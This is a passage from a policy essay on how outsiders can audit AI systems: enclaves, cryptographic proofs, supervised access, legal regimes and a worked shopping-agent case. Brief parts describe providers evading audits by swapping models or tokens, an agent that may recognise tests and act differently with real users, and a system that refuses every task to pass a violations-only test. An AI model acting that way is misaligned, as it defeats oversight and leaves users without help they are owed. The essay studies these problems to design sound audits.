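or 13 such chips just to hold the weights. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, and the timing of that traffic could reveal something about the model's design. Extending the method to many chips is the next step for Trask and colleagues. The US government is interested too. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research agreement in March.

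Many legal audits wouldn't need such a large model. When Amsterdam ran journalists' tests on its own computers, the journalists had to trust the totals the city sent back. An enclave could have proved that the city had run the agreed program. An enclave could also run a vendor's hiring model on an employer's applicant records and release only the selection rates.

Even totals can reveal personal data. Suppose an auditor asks how many women over 60 the tool rejected and gets 41. She then asks for the same count without the people who applied on 3 May, and gets 40. If she knows that only one woman over 60 applied that day, she now knows that the tool rejected that woman. The two sides therefore have to consider what a series of answers would reveal together, and could, for example, set a minimum group size.

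### Is the audited model the one people use?

A company could have a careful model audited in the enclave and run a cheaper one on its website. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes using attestation to link the audited model to the one the public uses. The first enclave runs the audit and publishes a signed record of the result, along with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The public model runs in a second enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the record. Each answer then comes with an attestation that it came from the audited model.

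Their prototype used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit into an enclave without a GPU. It was very slow:

| | Enclave | Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Words or word pieces (tokens) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

If an auditor ran 3,000 tests with answers of 500 tokens each, the enclave would take more than nine days and the GPU about two hours. The enclave run would still cost only about $87, so an occasional audit is affordable, but nobody would run a public service this way. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. The drop in accuracy also matters, because the results of auditing a compressed model may not apply to the full one.

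Cryptographic proofs could confirm a model's identity without relying on a chip manufacturer. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, a sealed fingerprint that it can't change later, and then proves that a particular answer came from that model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one such system, FlashProve. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) notes that FlashProve handles a model with about 400 billion parameters, but by default each proof checks only one token. Solberg's system proves a whole exchange of 4,096 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model for 6.4 cents. But the system would gradually leak secret weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

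Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that such systems prove things about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while companies normally serve a version with different arithmetic. This objection is serious for audits because Solberg's whole-number version of one model chose the same next token as the original in only 86.3% of positions. Song suggests checking random samples of the computation the company actually performed. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass, which is enough to turn a lawful answer into an unlawful one.

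For a legal audit, the commitment or attestation would have to cover the system prompt and tools as well as the weights.

### A zero-knowledge audit of training data

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZkAudit, which lets a developer answer questions about its training data without showing anyone the data. For example, a photographer might want to know whether a developer trained an image classifier on any of 20 photographs she has listed.

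1. The developer publishes commitments to its training images and to the finished weights. These reveal nothing about the images but prevent the developer from swapping them later.
2. It publishes a proof that training on those images produced those weights.
3. The photographer or her auditor specifies a calculation.
4. The developer runs the calculation privately, then publishes the answer and a proof that it is correct.
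5. Anyone can check the proofs, which takes about ten milliseconds each.

The calculation could be

H = number of training images x for which the highest s(x, w) ≥ t

where w is any of the 20 photographs, s measures how similar two images are, and t is a threshold. If the developer reports H = 0 when the true answer is 3, it can't produce a valid proof, unless it breaks the underlying cryptography.

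The calculation uses similarity because a search for identical files would miss a photograph that the developer had resized. Somebody has to choose the similarity threshold t, since the search will miss cropped copies if t is too high and count other people's pictures of the same mountain if it is too low.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran a copyright audit of this kind on 1,020 photographs of flowers, using a small image classifier with a few million parameters. The audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. Checking the demographic make-up of a dataset would cost the same. The $108 seems to exclude the proof of training, which cost at least $282 for a classifier within one percentage point of normal accuracy. In their most expensive audit, which cost $8,456, they trained a film recommendation model twice to see how changing its inputs affected the recommendations.

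These prices are reasonable for small models, but at 10 cents per image, checking a billion images would cost about $100 million. Computing has become cheaper since 2024 and the methods have improved, but a large model's training set is far more varied than a set of flower images.

### How far the proofs have scaled

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The proof covers only parts of the computation. For a challenge of 512 tokens of text, proving those parts took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest. Committing to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model took roughly another half hour.

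This is impressive progress from a flower classifier. But if a developer trained the largest model on a trillion tokens and had to prove all of it at that speed, one challenge at a time, it would take

(10¹² / 512) × 130.6 seconds ≈ 8,000 years

Thousands of machines could share the work, but this would be enormously expensive, so for now a developer of a large model could realistically prove only samples of its training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this research as still at the prototype stage.

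Proofs about training are more realistic for smaller models, many of which are used to make legally important decisions. The survey cites Confidential-PROFITT, a method that lets a developer prove it trained a decision tree under specified fairness constraints without revealing the tree or the data. Rotterdam's welfare model also used decision trees, so proofs about systems like it may become practical long before proofs about the training of a frontier chatbot.

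*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends enclaves where everyone is willing to trust the hardware, and zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose evidence other people need to recheck later. In a court case, for example, the other side's expert could verify the same proof years afterwards.

### What a correct proof can leave out

Even if the photographer gets the answer H = 0 with a valid proof, the developer could still have benefited from her work. ZkAudit allows training to start from a public model that someone else trained, and the proof covers only the training after that point. If the earlier training included her photographs, the answer would be correct but misleading.

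A developer could also alter her photographs until their similarity fell below t. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit doesn't protect against manipulated data. If the developer skips the proof of training, as it would probably have to for a very large model, it could commit to a dataset with her photographs removed. A law could require developers to publish commitments when they train a model, before anyone has complained. This would stop them from changing the dataset during a dispute, but wouldn't show that it was complete.

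If the answer is H = 3, the photographer has good evidence that the developer used her work, but a court would still have to decide whether the use was lawful.

Even with complete data, an auditor can be misled by asking the wrong question. If two New York employers pooled their data, a zero-knowledge proof could confirm their combined impact ratio while hiding a much worse one at the smaller employer. An auditor who can look through the records might notice the difference, but one who receives only the combined ratio would have to think of asking for each employer's ratio in advance.

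### Supervised rooms and restricted interfaces

Simpler arrangements give an auditor more freedom to explore. Charnock and colleagues think enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale. They suggest that companies borrow safeguards from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms, escorts, background checks, confidentiality agreements and accounts that expire automatically.

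Like Casper and colleagues, they also favour restricted research interfaces, which let an evaluator examine a model's activations or retrain the model through an API without downloading the weights. An auditor could follow up an unexpected result immediately, without getting the company's approval for each new piece of code.

The company still takes some risk. Evaluators can sometimes use output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and someone who audits several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Supervision also takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks, partly because other industries already manage similar ones.

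The company normally runs the room or the interface, so it can watch the auditor's questions, and she has to trust that it has connected her to the right model or the full dataset. The secure environments for platform data under the Digital Services Act raise similar issues, and the publishers who searched OpenAI's training data went to court over interrupted searches and erased results. A supervised room therefore works best when a judge or regulator can punish the company for interfering. An evaluator without that backing, or one who wants to keep her questions secret for the next test, benefits more from an enclave.

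## What the cases share, where they differ and how to design access

Laws that open AI systems to outsiders differ mainly in who can use them and for what purpose:

| Regime | Who gets access | To what | Trigger | Purpose | Safeguards | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | An auditor the employer chooses | Counts of applicants and results | Yearly, if the employer thinks the law applies | Comparing selection rates | Totals only | The employer, which must post a summary |
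| Freedom of information (Rotterdam) | Anyone | Code, variables, the model file | A request | Any | Privacy exemptions | Whoever asked |
| DSA, public data | Independent researchers | Public posts and similar data | Application to the company | Systemic risks | Data protection conditions | The researcher |
| DSA, non-public data | Vetted researchers | Data named in the application | A regulator's approval | Systemic risks | Secure environments | The researcher |
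| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission and its experts | Documents, then code, weights and internal tools | Inadequate documents, or a systemic risk | The Act's own rules, systemic risks | Confidentiality, vetted experts | The Commission |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | Documentation, datasets, logs | An authority's request | The Act's own rules, fundamental rights | Confidentiality, source code as a last resort | The authority, within limits |
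| US civil discovery | The other side's lawyers and experts | Relevant evidence, including training data and logs | A lawsuit | The claims in the case | Protective orders, de-identification | The court and the parties, with redactions |
| US testing agreements | CAISI | Models, often without safeguards | The developer's consent | National security | Confidentiality, classified facilities | CAISI, which rarely does |
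| California's SB 53 | Nobody, though the state and public receive reports | Summaries the company writes | A new model or serious incident | Catastrophic risks | Trade secret redactions | The company |
| China's filing rules | The internet regulator | Test results, details of training data | Before public launch | Legality of content, including political content | Confidentiality duties on officials | The regulator, which lists approved services |

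### Who gets the deepest access

Access tends to be strongest where the purpose is narrow and the recipient is the state or a litigant, and weakest for independent researchers who want to check whether a deployed system breaks the law.

Discovery fits this pattern best, since the publishers suing OpenAI got training data and millions of conversations for use in one set of copyright claims. CAISI's agreements also fit, as do both parts of the EU AI Act, though so far only in the text of the law. The DSA fits as the opposite case, since researchers have broad rights but have struggled to use them.

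The laws in New York and California don't fit the pattern of narrower purposes coming with deeper access so well. Both have narrow purposes, but New York's auditors can't demand anything from the vendor, and California's officials receive only what the company writes. China doesn't fit well either, because its regulator gets fairly deep access for a broad purpose.

Rotterdam is the clearest exception, because anyone could have requested the model for any reason. But no other city gave the journalists a working model, and Rotterdam released the training data by mistake.

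The power to punish a refusal seems to predict access better than a narrow purpose does. A judge and the European Commission can punish a refusal, while a New York auditor can't. CAISI can't either, but it keeps most results confidential, so companies lose little by giving it access.

Giving the deepest access to few people is reasonable, partly because a dozen lawyers under a court order can keep secrets more easily than hundreds of researchers can. But outside China, no regime in the table clearly combines deep access to private companies' systems with a mandate to check whether those systems obey the law in general.

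### China's filing tests

China tests the legality of a chatbot's answers before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) require a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Inspectors can require the company to explain the source, size and type of its training data.

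The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets numerical thresholds:

- Reviewers read at least 4,000 random items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- Testers ask at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

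Other countries could adopt the limit on refusals. An agent that refuses every task commits no violations, so a useless product could pass a legal test that counts only violations. But the 90% threshold is quite loose. It allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% would still pass about one time in six.

The larger problem is what the standard counts as unacceptable. It lists discrimination and infringement of intellectual property alongside inciting subversion of state power and harming the country's image. Officials can use the same access to check whether a chatbot discriminates and whether it criticises the government. This is a strong argument against a general power to inspect AI for "illegal content". An access law should name the legal rules it covers, exclude political speech, and let companies challenge a demand for access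 in court.

### Regulators, appointed experts and researchers

A regulator can compel access and impose a penalty, but it has limited staff and its own priorities. Experts it appoints can supply skills it lacks, though they work on the questions it sets. Independent researchers study questions that officials neglect, such as how often Grok produced sexualised images. However, they are harder to supervise, and a leak could harm the people whose data they hold.

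The supply of experts is a problem for all of these arrangements. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of leading developers. People who share a social circle and a view of which risks matter may overlook the same problems. For example, experts in catastrophic risk might not think to check an agent's claims about refunds.

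In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedding" outside evaluators with employee-like access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for access equal to that of senior staff doing similar work, editorial control and protection from retaliation. It also says embedding should complement broader access for researchers, not replace it. That seems right, because embedded evaluators depend on an invitation and mostly study the developer.

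A sensible arrangement would give regulators and their experts the model weights, source code and internal emails, and give vetted researchers samples of logs in secure environments. Researchers who need only the public product could rely on a safe harbour.

### Routine or triggered access

Routine audits can find violations that nobody suspected. They also carry less stigma, since every company has to go through them. But a yearly audit can become a formality, as some of New York's did.

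Triggered access concentrates effort where something has gone wrong, but somebody has to notice first, which a rejected job applicant often can't.

Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of audits to how fast things change. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the live system's behaviour automatically. A certificate would lapse when a material change undermined its assumptions. Illinois has chosen yearly audits of large developers from January 2028, but these cover catastrophic risks.

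For ordinary legal rules, a small routine sample of logs could trigger a deeper investigation. The threshold for that investigation should be lower than proof of a violation, because the deeper access often provides the proof.

### Fixed lists or access matched to the question

With a fixed list, companies know which records to keep and can't spend months arguing about whether a system prompt is relevant. But lists go out of date, and experiments such as *AuditBench* suggest that the most useful tools depend on what the auditor is looking for.

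The alternative is to match the access to the question. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations that Stosz and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). It also requires that evaluators have enough computing power and time, and the freedom to choose their methods and present their results (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*). The weakness is that a company and an auditor will read "sufficient" differently.

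Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for settling such disputes. Before testing, the evaluator records the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed. An oversight body checks that the request is proportionate. A company that objects must offer an alternative, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision.

Brundage and colleagues instead start from how much confidence the audience needs. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a developer's safety and security:

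| Level | Duration | Typical access | Rough cost | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training data, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years | White-box access, all training data, any internal process | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
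| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods unknown to the designers |

The paper describes the costs as very uncertain and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. The levels help readers interpret a result, since "we found no violations" means little if the auditor mostly relied on the company's own statements. They are less useful for choosing evidence in a legal case, where one search of the training data may be enough.

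The best option is probably a short fixed minimum of access plus a procedure for requesting more. The minimum could include the production system prompt, a version history, a random sample of logs and permission to send enough queries. An auditor would have to justify any request beyond that.

### Binding the developer or the deployer

A rule that bound only developers would be simple to enforce, because there are far fewer developers than deployers and they usually have more money and technical staff. But the deployer decides what the system is for and often holds the records of what happened. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of one model that both screens job applicants and drafts emails. Only the screening may need an independent audit.

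An access rule that binds only the deployer also fails if the deployer can't get what the auditor needs. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about its algorithm. The agency then failed to give the state's auditor general credible, complete and timely data.

The law should therefore bind whichever company controls the resource, and require developers to cooperate with audits of products built on their models. An employer doesn't need to see the developer's secrets, because the auditor could examine both companies' systems and give each company only the findings about its own.

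### Who pays and who chooses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. If one agency refused a top rating, the bank could go to another, which gave agencies an incentive to be lenient. AI auditors have the same incentive when the companies they audit choose and pay them, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

A company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint a "skilled person" to review a firm at the firm's expense. Kalkar and colleagues want a mandatory fund that would collect fees from companies and assign auditors to them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pool that developers would set up through their own industry body. A voluntary pool would be quicker to start, but companies could stop contributing if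 they disliked the results.

Companies have a reasonable argument for some choice over who audits them, because an assigned auditor may not understand the product or may have ties to a competitor. A right to object for a stated reason would address this without letting the company choose its own auditor.

Separating payment from selection doesn't remove every conflict of interest. AEF-1 includes a question about whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the company or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses people who recently left, past consultants and people with a job offer. He cites an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which was accurate because the question is so narrow. The scientific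 journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

Longer disclosure periods would impose very little burden, but bans are more difficult. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that cooling-off periods, which delay moves between auditors and developers, restrict people's careers and could make recruitment harder. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

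### Findings and evidence of crimes

People harmed by an AI system need to know what an audit found. But if every finding becomes public immediately, companies will fear lawsuits and resist thorough audits, as New York's employers did. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow publication after a time-limited redaction process that protects only specified interests, such as privacy and security. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company, the oversight body and, where action is needed, a regulator or court. They would give the public a structured statement of the result and its limits.

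For a legal audit, that statement should include at least the violation rate, the sample size, the system version and what the auditor couldn't examine. Someone who sues should also be able to ask a court for the full report.

Connecticut's pilot programme offers companies a different incentive, because those that pass verification can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This could encourage audits, but a certificate based on shallow access might help a company defeat a valid claim. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

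Auditors need a separate rule for handling evidence of a crime. US securities law requires a financial auditor who finds likely illegal acts to tell the company's management and make sure the audit committee knows. If the act is material and the company fails to deal with it, the matter eventually goes to the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI auditors could follow similar steps, and report immediately to the authorities if somebody is in danger.

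An auditor reading 20,000 user chats to check for misleading adverts may find people admitting to tax evasion or drug use. If the auditor had to report them all, an audit of a company would turn into a search of its customers. A law could forbid such reports, with a narrow exception for threats to life.

### Penalties for obstruction

Suppose there is a probability q that an audit will find a violation costing the company L, and the fine for refusing access is F. A company that cares only about money will refuse if

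F < q × L

A 50% chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $5 million, so any fine below that is too low. The fines under New York's hiring law would be far below $5 million.

A law could instead let the regulator treat an unjustified refusal as evidence of the violation. If the company then bears the full loss L, it never loses less by refusing than by cooperating, because q can't exceed 1. Brundage and colleagues recommend such adverse inferences, which financial auditors already use when clients withhold information.

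Treating missing records as evidence against a company (an "adverse inference") risks punishing one that never had the records or lost them innocently. In those cases, an auditor could report that there wasn't enough evidence, and the law could separately penalise a failure to keep required records. Adverse inferences are also much easier to justify in civil cases than in criminal ones.

### Small firms

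The lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit, $300,000, is 0.06% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 15% for one with $2 million. Illinois limits its audits to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

That threshold makes sense for catastrophic risks from frontier models, but a small vendor's hiring tool can reject thousands of people unlawfully. Exempting small firms from legal audits altogether would be a mistake. They could pay lower fees into a common fund and have simpler duties, such as keeping an anonymised table of applicants, scores and outcomes. A regulator could check the table with standard software for much less than a frontier audit costs.

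### Audits across borders

Testing whether an agent follows Kenyan law requires people who know Kenyan law and can run the agent. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. There is no record of Kenya running the models, so the exercise doesn't show that its experts could repeat the test or investigate a surprising result themselves.

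Developers could give foreign authorities free queries and samples of conversations with residents of the authorities' own countries. If every country demanded the weights, they would be more likely to be stolen, and an authoritarian government could use broad access to logs to find its critics. Countries could also share test results, but the model's full answers would be more useful than a pass or fail result, because an answer that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another.

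### A worked example: a shopping agent

Kolt and colleagues give fraudulent marketing claims as an example of conduct that a legally aligned system would avoid. Suppose an online retailer in the EU uses an agent, built on another company's model, to recommend products and answer questions, and an investigator wants to know how often the agent misleads customers.

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, false information about, for example, a product's price or main features is misleading if it is likely to change the average consumer's decision, even if the retailer didn't intend this. The investigator therefore has to show that a statement was false and likely to change that decision, but can start without access to emails that might show intent.

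| Step | Minimum access | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the law and write scoring rules | The countries served and the law the agent is meant to follow | Retailer |
| 2. Establish the facts | Dated records of prices, stock and product details | Retailer |
| 3. Run staged conversations | Thousands of automated queries to the live agent, with version numbers | Retailer |
| 4. Measure the rate in real use | A random sample of 20,000 de-identified conversations | Retailer or developer |
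| 5. Find the cause | System prompt, tool outputs, a copy of the agent to edit and rerun | Retailer, with the developer's help |
| 6. Test the model separately | API access to the same model version | Developer |
| 7. Find out who knew, if the penalty depends on it | Complaints, internal tests, emails | Both, through a regulator or court |

The dated records in step 2 matter because "only two left" may have been true on Tuesday and false on Wednesday. Several lawyers should label the difficult statements, since "the best jacket for winter" could be a factual claim or ordinary sales talk.

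Staged conversations allow controlled comparisons. The investigator could pick two similar jackets, one with a much higher profit margin for the retailer, and ask the agent whether each is waterproof. If the agent exaggerates only about the more profitable one, that is a useful lead. But staged conversations can't show how often the agent misleads customers.

The investigator needs the logs to estimate how often the agent makes misleading statements. Suppose software compares the agent's claims in 20,000 conversations with the product records and flags 500. If lawyers find misleading statements in 20 of those 500, that is 0.1% of all conversations, with a 95% range of about 0.06% to 0.14%.

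The software may have missed some cases. If lawyers read 1,000 of the unflagged conversations and find nothing, the rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three. That would be about 55 misleading conversations among the other 18,500, more than the software found. Reading 10,000 would lower that limit to about three among the remaining 9,500. Lawyers would have to do this much reading even with more access to the model.

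Step 5 distinguishes causes that look the same to a customer. The agent might say that a jacket is nearly sold out because the stock database is wrong, because the system prompt includes an instruction to create urgency, or because the model made it up. The investigator can check the database output, then delete that instruction and rerun the same conversations. If the false claims continue with correct data and a neutral prompt, step 6 can show whether the model also makes them outside the retailer's product.

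None of these steps requires the weights. The investigator might need them if the agent behaved perfectly in staged tests but misled real customers in similar conversations, which could mean that it recognises tests. Even then, replaying the real conversations through the live agent would be an easier first step.

If the retailer is a marketplace as large as Amazon, a vetted researcher could try to get the logs under the DSA. For a small online shop, the investigator would probably have to be a consumer protection authority or have a court order.
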